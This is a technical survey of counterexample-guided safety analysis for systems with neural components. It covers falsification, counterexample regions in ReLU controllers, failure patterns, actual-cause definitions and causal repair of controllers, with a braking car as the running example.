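# Counterexample-guided analysis of safety failures in learning-enabled systems: finding causes and restricting component outputs

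## Learned components in a control loop, and what a counterexample shows

Counterexample-guided analysis is a way of making machines safer by studying specific failures. Engineers search a model or simulation of a machine for a run in which it does something it must never do. They work out why that run went wrong, then change or restrict the machine so that the same failure cannot recur. The method was developed for checking hardware and software. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also applied it to cars, aircraft and robots that contain neural networks.

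A *learning-enabled component* is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) uses this term. A *learning-enabled system* combines at least one such component with conventional parts, such as brakes, motors and hand-written control software.

### The closed loop

Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe a simple system of this kind with four parts. A sensor, usually a camera, produces an image of the surroundings. A perception network turns the image into an estimate of some quantity, such as the distance to the car in front. A controller turns the estimate into a command. The dynamics, meaning the physics of the vehicle, turn the command into a new position and speed, and the camera takes its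 next picture from there. Write *s* for the state of the vehicle and *e* for conditions such as light and weather, and one turn of the loop is:

- image = camera(*s*, *e*)
- estimate = network(image)
- command = controller(estimate)
- next *s* = dynamics(*s*, command)

The last line supplies the *s* of the first, which is why engineers call this a *closed loop*. Mitra and colleagues' running example is an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line, and the steering follows the estimate. If the estimate is off by half a metre, the aircraft steers slightly wrong, and the camera takes the next image from the wrong position. The error in one frame has then changed the network's next input, which never happens when a developer runs the same network on a fixed set of photographs.

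Systems differ in how they are divided into parts. In many, the controller is itself a neural network, and some recent driving systems use a single trained model to turn camera images into a planned path.

### Why a good score does not make the loop safe

Developers usually score a network by comparing its outputs on recorded data with the right answers. This is open-loop testing, since the network's outputs don't affect its later inputs. It is easy to run and repeat, but it can miss dangerous behaviour.

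*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that standard measures of object detection treat all errors equally, regardless of their consequences. A network that misses one car in a thousand has an excellent score whether the missed cars are on a side street or in the lane ahead.

Another reason is that recordings come from situations that competent drivers get into. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), lists this first among the structural reasons why the two kinds of test disagree. On recordings, a driving model faces the expert's states, while in the loop it faces the states its own actions produce. Small deviations can then compound until the car is somewhere the training data hardly cover.

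*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop and closed-loop results for driving models. Across seven models, the distance between the predicted path and the human driver's path had no significant correlation with the driving score in simulation (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). The model with the smallest path error had the second-worst driving score. A newer open-loop score that includes collisions and progress correlated much more strongly with the driving score (rank correlation 0.90 across eight models). These samples are small, and the driving score also penalises slow driving, so it is only partly a measure of safety. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compares the two kinds of test more directly. It reports that tests on fixed datasets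 missed many of the safety violations that appeared in the loop, but that large prediction errors in the dataset tests always led to severe violations.

In the clearest recent case, information about the danger was present inside the model. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that takes in camera images, writes out its reasoning and then generates a path. They built pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the lane. A linear decoder could tell almost without error from the model's internal representation whether the obstacle was there. Yet 58.1% of the sampled paths ran into the space the obstacle occupied, and the planned braking depended far more on the car's recent speed than on the obstacle. Letting the model replan as the car approached did not help. Over 24 reconstructed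 scenes, front collisions rose from about one run in four without the added obstacle to about four in five with it, although gentle braking would still have been enough to avoid it.

On ordinary recordings, the same model's paths touched the object ahead in only 2.5% of samples, mostly because the objects were cars parked at the kerb and the situation required no braking. Cercola and colleagues observe that human drivers rarely get into the critical state, so the logs rarely contain it. Their results concern one model, mostly in simulation, but they show that a car can pass a test of perception alone and still hit the obstacle.

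### Safety properties and signal temporal logic

Engineers need an exact definition of failure to look for failures systematically. A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens. For the taxiing aircraft, the property might be that it never strays more than a given number of metres from the centre line. This property concerns the physical state of the system, not pixels or the network's accuracy.

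Many researchers write such properties in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. The Toyota Research Institute of North America credits it, in a set of slides, to a 2004 paper by Maler and Nickovic. The operator G means "at all times in the interval", F means "at some time in the interval", and ordinary connectives such as "and" and "not" combine the pieces. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, use the following form for an automatic emergency-braking system:

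G[0,T] (dist(t) ≥ τ)

In words: from time 0 to time T, the distance between the car and the obstacle is always at least τ.

A run either satisfies this formula or violates it, but a yes or no gives little help in searching for failures. STL therefore also has a numerical reading, the *robustness* of a run. For this formula it is the smallest margin that occurs at any time:

ρ = min over t in [0,T] of (dist(t) − τ)

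Suppose τ is 5 m. If the car's minimum distance during a run is 7 m, the robustness is +2 m. If the minimum is 3.5 m, the robustness is −1.5 m. A positive value means the run satisfies the property by that margin, and a negative value means the run violates it.

Choosing the property takes judgement, because an analysis can only find failures of the property that the engineers wrote down. The Toyota slides call a bare "never crash" insufficient for a car that shares the road with an adversarial driver, since some crashes are beyond the car's control. A usable requirement has to state such exceptions.

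### Verification, falsification and counterexamples

*Verification* aims to prove that every run the model allows satisfies the property, while *falsification* searches for a run that violates it. *ARCH-COMP 2021* (Ernst, 2021), a report on a yearly competition between tools, describes falsification as finding starting conditions and inputs over time, within given limits, that steer the system into a violation. The usual tools simulate a run, compute its robustness, or how close it came to a violation, and use that number to choose the next inputs to try. Robustness can guide the search because a run with a margin of half a metre is a better place to continue than one with a margin of twenty metres.

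A run that violates the property is a *counterexample*. Engineers can reproduce it from the starting state and the inputs alone. One counterexample refutes the claim that the modelled system is always safe, but a search that finds none does not prove the claim, however long it ran, because it may not have tried a failing run.

Engineers can apply either method to the network alone or to the whole loop. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, distinguish the two by their specifications. A specification for a network alone usually requires the outputs to stay within a given range for all inputs in a given set, while one for a network in a control loop usually constrains the states of the physical system. Checking the network alone is harder with cameras, because nobody can specify, in terms of pixels, the correct distance for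 every possible image. Mitra and colleagues describe one way round this, the *perception contract*, which limits how far the estimate may differ from the true value. Tools that check only a network's inputs against its outputs cannot prove such a contract, because the true value appears in neither. Engineers can instead collect evidence for the contract and then prove the rest of the loop safe on the assumption that it holds.

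Dreossi and colleagues search for perception errors that make the whole system unsafe. They cannot check every possible image, because a colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels has 256 to the power of 1.8 million variants. They first replace the perception network with an imaginary one that is always right, and work out from which starting distances and speeds the car is safe. They then repeat this with an imaginary network that is always wrong. The network's errors can affect safety from the starting conditions that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. They look for images that the real network gets wrong only under these conditions, then run the full system to see whether those errors lead to a violation. Many do not, for example because the car was still far away.

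Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, used both methods on one braking system. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. In the greyscale version of the problem, falsification found a violation in 3,464 cells, and they proved the other 6,536 safe. The search for violations took the least computation of any part of the procedure, and plain random sampling found most of them. The whole analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, nearly all of it spent on cells that an earlier method had left undecided. For a harder version with colour images, they settled a little over 80% of the cells.

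These proofs also have limits. Akinwande and colleagues could not put a real camera into a mathematical proof, so they replaced it with a small neural network that generates an image for each state. Their guarantee covers the system with that network, and no formal result relates the network to the real camera. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, explains that tools for computing which states the loop can reach work only over a finite period, because their approximation errors accumulate from step to step. Proofs without a time limit need other techniques.

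Approximation can also produce false alarms. To avoid missing real failures, a verifier often uses a coarser model that allows more behaviour than the real system has. Engineers call a crash that is possible in the coarse model but not in the real system a *spurious counterexample*. They have to rule this out before they draw any lesson from a failed run.

### Where the method comes from

The use of counterexamples goes back to model checking, which two research groups invented independently in the early 1980s. A model checker explores every state that a finite model of a circuit or program can reach. If a safety property fails, the tool prints a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. Many engineers found this sequence more useful than the proofs because it showed them where to start looking for the bug.

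Real designs soon had too many states to explore. In 2000 Edmund Clarke and colleagues published *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, in which a tool first checks a coarse model of the design. The coarse model includes everything the design can do, so if it is safe, the design is too. If the check yields a counterexample, the tool replays it on the detailed design. If the failure also occurs there, the design has a bug. If not, the model was too coarse at that point, so the tool adds detail there and checks again. Tran and Xiang mention an early tool by Pulina and Tacchella that combines abstraction with refinement for neural networks.

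*Counterexample-guided synthesis*, which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues developed in the mid-2000s for writing programs automatically, uses the failures to change the design. One procedure proposes a program that works on all the examples collected so far, and another searches for an input on which it fails. That input joins the examples, and the first procedure must then propose a program that works on it too. The work on learning-enabled systems draws on both ideas, but it is harder because an engineer can't trace a trained network's mistake to a line of code.

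### A braking car

The later steps can be illustrated with a car travelling at 10 m/s towards a stopped obstacle. Once a second, its controller chooses to coast or to brake. Coasting keeps the speed at 10 m/s, so the car covers 10 m before the next decision. Once the car begins to brake, it keeps braking. Its speed falls by 5 m/s every second, so it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop.

A perception network estimates the car's distance to the obstacle with an error of up to 2 m. A neural controller receives this estimate and coasts if it exceeds 18 m and brakes otherwise. The safety property is G[0,10] (dist(t) ≥ 0), which means that for ten seconds the car never passes the point where the obstacle begins. Stopping exactly at that point counts as safe, to keep the arithmetic simple.

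Falsification finds this run, which starts 29 m from the obstacle:

| Time | True distance | Reading | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 29 m | between 27 and 31 m | coast |
| 1 s | 19 m | 21 m | coast |
| 2 s | 9 m | between 7 and 11 m | brake |

At the first and last decisions, any reading within the permitted error gives the same command. The car begins to brake with 9 m left but needs 10 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s. If the calculation ignores the collision, the car stops 1 m past the limit, and the robustness of the run is −1 m.

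Both components met their specifications. The reading of 21 m was within 2 m of the true distance, and the controller coasted because 21 m is above the 18 m threshold. Checking either component alone would have found nothing wrong, yet the car crashed. The engineers now have to find out whether the error in the reading, the 18 m threshold, or something else in the design caused the crash. They also have to decide which outputs to forbid, and at which distances, so that the car always stops in time without braking for every distant obstacle.

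## From a single counterexample to a region of unsafe inputs

A single failed run shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. The braking car crashed from a starting distance of 29 m after a reading of 21 m, and its engineers need to know whether few or many such combinations lead to a crash.

The unsafe region for this car can be calculated by hand. The car travels 10 m each time it coasts and needs another 10 m to stop, so it crashes if it coasts with less than 20 m left. It coasts when the reading exceeds 18 m, and the reading can be up to 2 m too high, so it can coast too late at any true distance between 16 and 20 m. Because each coasting step covers 10 m, the dangerous starting distances are 16 to 20 m, 26 to 30 m, 36 to 40 m, and so on. If starting distances are spread evenly from 10 to 40 m and reading errors from −2 to +2 m, one run in five ends in a crash.

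A trained network's behaviour is spread over thousands of learned weights, so nobody can find the region of unsafe inputs by reading off a threshold. Some tools compute the exact set of unsafe inputs, while others produce more examples of the failure or a rule that describes it.

### Where a network is a single affine map

The exact methods for networks rely on a property of the *ReLU*, a common building block that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, the whole network is an affine map, which multiplies the inputs by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. The inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Researchers call such networks *piecewise linear* because they are affine on each polytope.

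Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use this property to generalise a counterexample. For a network g and a counterexample z₀, the *counterexample region* is the largest polytope ι that contains z₀ and on which a single affine map ω agrees with the network:

z₀ ∈ ι, and ω(z) = g(z) for all z in ι

Despite its name, the region can also contain safe inputs. Suppose the braking car's controller is a single ReLU, max(0, reading − 18), and the car coasts when the output is above zero. The region around the crash then contains every situation with a reading of at least 18 m, including one where the car is 100 m from the obstacle and can safely coast. The unsafe inputs are those in the region where the true distance is below 20 m and the reading is within 2 m of the true distance. On a plot of true distance against reading,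 they fill a triangle with corners at (16, 18), (20, 18) and (20, 22). Engineers can find this triangle with algebra alone because they can replace the network with ω inside the region.

### From a proof about the car to a check on the network

The engineers also need to know which commands count as unsafe. VerSAILLE, the part of Teuber and colleagues' method that addresses this, starts from a *control envelope*, a description of the commands allowed in each state. The envelope comes with a proof that any controller using only those commands is safe indefinitely. The proof is written in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with physical processes.

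In their cruise-control example, a car follows another at a gap p and relative speed v, and can brake with strength B. The proof rests on an *invariant*, a condition that stays true throughout every permitted run:

p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v²

In words, the gap is always large enough for an emergency stop. VerSAILLE generates a question about the network alone: does it output a command that the envelope allows in every state that satisfies the invariant? If so, each command leads to another state that satisfies the invariant, so the car never crashes, however long the trip.

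A negative answer is less conclusive, because the envelope may forbid some harmless commands and the invariant may include states that the car never reaches with this controller. Engineers still need to simulate runs from the unsafe region to see whether they end in a crash.

### Enumerating regions and removing spurious ones

Most network verifiers accept only linear constraints, and the v² in the invariant is not linear. Mosaic, the algorithm that Teuber and colleagues pair with VerSAILLE, adds linear approximations of each nonlinear constraint, chosen so that no violation is missed. It then divides the input space into non-overlapping tiles and gives the verifier one simple query per tile. For one of the networks they studied, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, whereas simply rewriting the constraints could have produced up to 39 trillion.

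Within each tile, the tool lists all the counterexample regions. It can follow the set of inputs through the network layer by layer, splitting the set whenever a ReLU is active for some inputs and inactive for others. Alternatively, it can call an existing verifier repeatedly, excluding each region after it is found. A network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N activation patterns (about 10^81 for 270 ReLUs), so the number of regions can grow exponentially with N. The actual number is far smaller because many ReLUs never switch within the states under study.

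The linear approximations also cause false alarms. Suppose the braking car's speed v can vary. After coasting for one second from distance d, the car has d − v metres left and needs v²/10 metres to stop. A crude approximation might use 10 m as the stopping distance for every speed between 5 and 10 m/s. A car travelling at 7 m/s, 16.5 m from the obstacle, with a reading of 18.4 m, coasts and has 9.5 m left. It needs only 4.9 m to stop, but the approximate check reports a violation because 9.5 m is less than 10 m.

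To remove such cases, Mosaic restores the exact constraints, replaces the network with ω and calls an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of conditions has a solution. If no point in the region violates the exact constraints, the counterexample is spurious and Mosaic discards the region. Every real violation lies in one of the regions it keeps, so if none remain, the system is proved safe.

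The solver's problem has only as many unknowns as the network has inputs, regardless of the number of ReLUs. This matters because exact reasoning about polynomials can take time that is doubly exponential in the number of unknowns. For M constraints, N ReLUs and I inputs, Teuber and colleagues give a worst-case running time of the order of

2^(M + N + 2^I)

compared with 2^(M + 2^(N + I)) if the solver had to handle the whole network. The method therefore suits controllers with a handful of numerical inputs. It does not suit a network that reads camera images.

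### Cruise control and collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues implemented the method in a tool called N³V, with code published as NCubeV. They trained two cruise-control networks, one with two layers of 64 ReLUs and one with four. Each analysis took between 47 seconds and five minutes on a laptop processor. For the larger network, the filter discarded between 1,306 and 5,658 spurious regions, depending on the approximation. The network chose unsafe commands on about 3% of its inputs, and a simulation started in one of the unsafe regions ended in a crash. After two more rounds of training, in which some runs started inside these regions, the network chose unsafe commands only at gaps below 0.08, on a scale that runs to 100.

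The harder test was a set of eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Each has six layers of 45 ReLUs, and the previous advice determines which one is used. The analysis assumed that the other aircraft stays in level flight. It proved two of the networks safe, those for "do not climb" and "do not descend", in about 20 minutes each. For each of the other six, it found between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions, taking 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In one of these failures, a pilot who has been told to climb is then advised to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

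The number of regions is a poor measure of danger, because it also depends on how finely the network divides up its inputs. Filtering was essential for the "do not climb" network, because all the violations the approximate check reported were spurious. The two proofs also assume level flight. When Teuber and colleagues let the other aircraft climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for both networks they had proved safe.

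### Patterns of failure in linear systems

A region of unsafe inputs does not show how a failure unfolds over time. *Behavioral Validation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Goyal, 2022) gives a complete account of this for systems with linear dynamics and no neural network.

His worked example is an oscillating particle that must stay below a threshold. Over 15 time steps, it can reach the threshold only at steps 3, 4, 5, 12 and 13. Each run therefore has a five-digit pattern, such as 11000, with a 1 for each of these steps at which the particle is in the unsafe zone and a 0 for each at which it is not. Only nine of the 32 conceivable patterns can occur, including the safe pattern 00000. For instance, no run is unsafe at step 3 and safe at step 4, which rules out every pattern that begins with 10.

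Because the dynamics are linear, a requirement such as "unsafe at step 3" is a linear condition on the starting state. A pattern can occur if some starting state satisfies all five of its conditions. Goyal's algorithm adds one condition at a time and abandons a pattern as soon as its conditions contradict each other. It stores the surviving patterns in a *binary decision diagram*, a branching graph in which every path is one pattern. The starting states that produce a pattern are exactly those that satisfy the conditions along its path. The patterns let a designer tell a brief overshoot from one that comes back later.

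Goyal proves that the diagram contains all the possible patterns and no others. Its size can grow exponentially, but it stayed manageable in his benchmarks. One system could be unsafe at 30 different steps, which allows over a billion conceivable patterns. Only 53 were possible, and the algorithm found them in 15 seconds. A 30-dimensional model of a line of vehicles took about a minute, and systems with unknown but bounded disturbances took up to ten minutes.

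He also merged equivalent parts of the diagrams to make them smaller. This took longer, and rounding errors sometimes changed the answer. In a version of the particle example with a disturbance, the merged diagram had 14 patterns instead of the correct 12.

Neural controllers make the dynamics nonlinear, so this calculation no longer works. In *NExG*, Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022) instead steer simulations towards a chosen state. They train a small network to estimate what change to the starting state will shift the system's later position by a given amount. The tool applies that change, simulates again, measures the remaining gap to the target and repeats. They tested it on 20 systems with up to six dimensions. Engineers can use it to produce more runs near a known failure, but it does not determine what happens between those runs.

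### Rules fitted to simulated runs

Engineers often have only a simulator, with no equations that a verifier could use. For such cases, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, fit a decision tree to simulated runs. The tree predicts a run's robustness from its starting state and control signals. Each branching point tests whether one input is below some value. Each endpoint, or *leaf*, holds the average robustness of the training runs that reach it.

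The algorithm looks for a leaf with a negative average or, if there is none, the leaf whose average is closest to zero. It then collects the conditions on the path to that leaf. In one example, the conditions on the input phi are phi ≤ 4.18 and phi ≤ 7.525, which reduce to the rule phi ≤ 4.18. The tool simulates random runs that satisfy the rule. If too few of them fail, it adds them to the data and fits a new tree.

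This method found failures in 33 of 37 test problems. Kundu and colleagues also trained neural networks to imitate the simulated systems and searched those networks for failures. That approach succeeded on only 14 problems, partly because it could not handle many of the properties.

On a model of an F-16 fighter's ground-collision avoidance system, the tree-based tool took 400 simulations to find one crash and 500 to find 50. The extra 49 crashes took about 100 more simulations, which suggests that roughly half the runs inside the rule were safe. This is consistent with Kundu and colleagues' definition of a rule, which only has to contain an input for which the tree predicts a failure. They designed rules to speed up the search, and a rule does not mark the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs.

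### What the methods deliver and what they cost

| Method | Result | Systems | Reported computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic (Teuber and colleagues) | All unsafe inputs, as regions with exact constraints | ReLU controllers with few inputs and a proved envelope | Up to 5 minutes for 256 ReLUs; up to 5.5 hours for 270 |
| Decision diagram (Goyal) | All possible failure patterns and their starting states | Linear systems with up to 30 dimensions | Up to about 10 minutes without merging |
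| Guided simulation (Goyal and colleagues) | Sample runs near a chosen state | Neural controllers in systems with up to 6 dimensions | Training a small network, then repeated simulation |
| Decision tree (Kundu and colleagues) | A readable rule for where to look | Systems with a simulator | About 1 second to 54 minutes |

These times are for different tasks, so they are not a ranking. Mosaic's times also exclude the work of proving an envelope, which can take an expert far longer than the computation.

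Teuber and colleagues compared N³V with four tools from the 2022 ARCH competition that analyse a neural controller together with its surroundings. Only one of these tools reached a verdict on the cruise-control problem. It took 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for a tenth of a second from 0.009% of the states. N³V took 124 seconds to prove the retrained network safe for unlimited time from all states outside the small remaining region. However, N³V's own developers made the comparison, and the other tools do not have a proved envelope to work from.

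When the paper appeared in 2024, 270 ReLUs was large for a check that covers every input. Comparable work had reached about 100, although tools that check only the area around individual inputs could handle hundreds of thousands. Exhaustive analysis takes much more computation when the system includes a camera, as in the braking study by Akinwande and colleagues.

Simulations take up most of the tree-based method's running time. The F-16 problem took 537 seconds on average, of which 470 went into the initial training runs. In a comparison with published results from the 2024 ARCH falsification competition, Kundu and colleagues' method generally needed more simulations than the other tools. On one car-following problem it used about 170, while the best tool used three. However, it found the F-16 failure, which most of the other tools missed.

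### How uneven sampling distorts a rule

A decision tree can only describe the runs in its data, and a search for failures samples runs unevenly. It moves towards low robustness and concentrates on regions where it has already found violations. Kundu and colleagues' tool does this too, since all the runs it adds after the first tree come from the region described by the tree's rule. This is a good way to find more failures, but it can misrepresent where they occur.

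Suppose the engineers begin with the braking car's crash from 29 m and try only starting distances between 24 and 34 m. A tree fitted to these runs may give the rule "the car can crash if it starts between 26 and 30 m away", which fits the data perfectly. But the engineers might conclude that a car starting from 18 or 38 m is safe, when it can crash from either distance. The actual condition for a crash is that the car coasts with less than 20 m left, and the starting distance is only an indirect sign of this.

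Averaging can hide the failure completely. Suppose the tree uses only the starting distance. If distances and errors vary evenly, half the runs that start between 26 and 30 m crash, going as much as 4 m past the limit. The other half stop with 6 to 10 m to spare. The average robustness of all these runs is +3 m, so the tree marks the whole range as safe. A larger tree that includes the reading errors could separate the two groups, but it would be harder to read.

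Random sampling avoids the bias towards known failures, but it can miss rare ones. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in random wind, and it completed a test of 30,000 time steps without a crash. N³V then found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. The danger arose only with particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produced, so a tree fitted to that test would have had no failures to describe.

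Uneven sampling can also make an irrelevant condition look important. Suppose the search finds the braking car's first crash in simulated rain and leaves the rain on while it tries similar starts. Of 100 rainy runs, 80 start between 26 and 30 m away, and the rest start anywhere from 10 to 40 m. Another 100 runs, in dry weather, start anywhere from 10 to 40 m. About 44 of the rainy runs and 20 of the dry ones will crash, even though rain has no effect on this car. A tree that uses only the weather would give rain as the condition for failure. To find out whether the rain matters, the engineers have to repeat the runs with the same starting distances and reading errors, changing only the weather.

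## Testing what caused a failure: counterfactuals and actual causes

A *counterfactual* is a variant of a run in which the engineers change chosen values and let the rest follow from the model. For example, they can rerun one of the braking car's rainy crashes in dry weather. If the car still crashes, the rain made no difference to whether it crashed.

Data from the original runs cannot replace this test, however strong the pattern. In every crash of the braking car, the controller first commands braking with less than 10 m left, and this never happens in a safe run. A rule fitted to the data could therefore use that command to identify crashes, even though the command did not cause them. If the controller had let the car coast instead, the car would still have hit the obstacle, and at full speed.

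Statistical findings also concern types of event, such as smoking and cancer, but engineers investigating a counterexample want the cause of one particular event, which researchers call its *actual cause*.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The simplest counterfactual test is whether the failure would have happened without the suspected cause. It goes wrong when there were two causes and either would have been enough. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest. The forest would still have burned without the first match, and also without the second, so neither match counts as a cause under this test. In 2005 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause that covers such cases.

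The definition needs a *causal model*, which is a set of variables with equations that connect them. Values that come from outside the model, such as the car's starting distance and speed, form the *context* and cannot be causes. No variable may depend on itself, even indirectly, so a closed loop needs a separate copy of its variables for each time step. For the braking car at time t, the equations are:

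- reading(t) = distance(t) + error(t)
- command(t) = coast if reading(t) > threshold, otherwise brake
- distance(t + 1) = distance(t) − 10, as long as the car coasts

The engineers also want to be able to change the errors and the threshold, so they include both as variables in the model. The notation [X ← x] means setting X to the value x and recomputing everything that depends on it.

Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, restate the definition as follows, with small changes of notation here. Take a model M, a context u and an outcome φ, such as the crash. The fact X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

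- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ
- AC2: the other variables can be divided into two groups, W and Z, so that for some values x′ and w
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the actual values
- AC3: no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true in the model. AC1 requires that the suspected cause, X, and the failure both happened. Under AC2(a), changing X must prevent the failure, but investigators may first change some other facts, W. To test whether the first arsonist caused the fire, for example, they may suppose that the second never dropped a match. AC2(b) ensures that changing W does not prevent the failure by itself. If W is changed but X is left as it was, the failure must still occur, even if investigators reset any of the remaining variables to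 their actual values. AC3 removes facts that contribute nothing from the cause.

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM applied the definition to counterexamples from hardware model checkers in 2009. These counterexamples are long timing diagrams, and their tool put a red dot on each signal value that caused the formula to fail. The tool needed only the diagram and the formula, because it changed recorded values without running the circuit again. For a car, changing a command at one step alters every later position, so engineers also need a model or simulator to recompute the run.

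### Several verdicts on one crash

The braking car coasted at 19 m because the reading of 21 m exceeded its 18 m threshold. The engineers can rerun this second of the journey with different values:

| Change at 1 s | Reading | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 m | coast | crash |
| Correct reading | 19 m | coast | crash |
| Threshold of 20 m | 21 m | coast | crash |
| Correct reading and threshold of 20 m | 19 m | brake | stops 9 m short |
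| Command changed to "brake" | 21 m | brake | stops 9 m short |

A correct reading alone does not prevent the crash, because 19 m is still above the 18 m threshold. Raising the threshold to 20 m alone does not prevent it either, because the incorrect reading of 21 m is still above it. Both changes together make the car brake in time.

Under the definition above, the reading error is still an actual cause on its own. The engineers may use a threshold of 20 m as the extra change W. The car then stops if the reading is correct and crashes if it is 2 m too high, so both parts of AC2 hold. By the same argument, with a correct reading as W, the 18 m threshold is also an actual cause on its own, so this case has the same structure as the example of the two arsonists.

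In 2015 Halpern proposed a stricter version, in which investigators may hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. Under that version, the error and the threshold together are the cause, and neither is a cause alone. Two engineers using different versions could therefore agree on every row of the table and still disagree about whether perception caused the crash.

The verdict also depends on which values the engineers consider. A threshold of 22 m would have made the car brake at a reading of 21 m, with no change to the network. With the old threshold, the car would also have braked at a reading of 18 m, which is within the network's permitted error of 2 m. If the engineers allow these values, either change alone prevents the crash.

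Changing the single command "coast" to "brake" at 19 m also prevents the crash, so coasting at 19 m was an actual cause. Braking at the start, 29 m away, would have stopped the car with 19 m to spare, so by the definition coasting at 29 m was a cause too. But that earlier decision was not a mistake, because the car could still have stopped safely a second later. Engineers can use a counterfactual to establish that a decision mattered, but they need to know which commands were safe at the distance where it was made before they can call it a mistake.

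### Causal repair of a controller

Lu and colleagues look for the cause of a failure by changing a component's outputs. They treat a neural network as a table of inputs and outputs, because it has too many weights for a useful causal model and its supplier may keep the weights secret. They then ask which entries in the table caused the failure and what values would have prevented it. To use the method, engineers must already suspect a particular component and have a simulator that can run the system with any replacement table.

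The first step divides the possible inputs and outputs into cells. The coarse table gives every input in a cell the same output, the centre of an output cell. The algorithm keeps halving the cells until the network's outputs for each input cell fall within one output cell and the system with the coarse table fails as the original did. Lu and colleagues prove that this process ends if the network's output changes at a limited rate and very small changes to that output do not alter the result of the run.

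The table then becomes a causal model. Each input cell has one yes-or-no variable per output level, which records whether the output is at least that high. Raising an output by three levels flips three variables, so the number of flipped variables gives the size of a correction. This size would be lost if the model recorded only whether an entry had changed.

Next, the algorithm fills in whole tables at random and simulates the system with each one until the system satisfies the property. The resulting table usually differs from the original almost everywhere. Finally, the algorithm flips the changed variables back towards their original values one at a time, keeping each reversal if the system still satisfies the property and undoing it otherwise. It reports the original values of the entries that remain changed as the cause and their new values as the repair.

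In the braking car example, the order of the reversals can change which decision is reported as the cause. Suppose the network reads 29 m at the start and 21 m a second later. Any table that brakes at either reading prevents the crash, and three-quarters of random tables do so. If the sampled table brakes at both readings and the algorithm restores shorter distances first, it puts back "coast" at 21 m, because the car is already braking by then, and must then keep "brake" at 29 m. It therefore reports the harmless decision at 29 m as the cause, and its repair makes the car stop 19 m before the obstacle. If it had restored longer distances first, it would have found the late decision at 21 m. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that different orders can lead to different repairs.

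#### When no random table works

If no sampled table prevents the failure, the algorithm reports that working tables are rare. The number of samples it needs is

N = (1/p − 1) × z²

where p is the largest share of working tables that the engineers are willing to overlook, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For p = 0.001, this gives 3,838 failed samples in a row. Lu and colleagues take such a result to suggest that the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the environment, in another component, or in the suspected component together with another.

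That inference is weak because a good repair can be rare among random tables. Suppose each entry has 20 possible outputs, and the failure disappears only if three particular entries each take one particular value. One random table in 8,000 meets this requirement, so 3,838 samples would miss all such tables about 62% of the time. The statistical statement would still be true, but the engineers would have ruled out the component as the cause when it needed only three corrections. Lu and colleagues recognise that many tables can work even if they are a tiny share of the total, and they propose using knowledge of the property to guide the search.

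#### The mountain-car test

They tested the method on the *mountain car*, a standard exercise for learned controllers. A car starts at rest in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill on the right. It has to reverse up the left-hand slope first to gain momentum. The controller, a small neural network, receives the position and velocity and outputs a force between −1 and 1. Each step of the simulation computes:

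- next position = position + velocity
- next velocity = velocity + 0.0015 × force − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

The property required the car to reach position 0.45 in fewer than 110 steps, but with the trained network it did not. The first step of the method divided position into 18 intervals and velocity into 14, giving 252 input cells with 20 possible outputs each. Lu and colleagues found three random tables that worked, then changed each one to be closer to the original. In simulation, the car reached the goal in time with each of the three repairs.

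The first repair changed 153 of the 252 entries. Moving back from the random table took 1,231 simulations and about two and a half hours on one processor core. Using binary search for this step reduced that to 880 simulations and 83 minutes. Nearly all of this time went into simulation.

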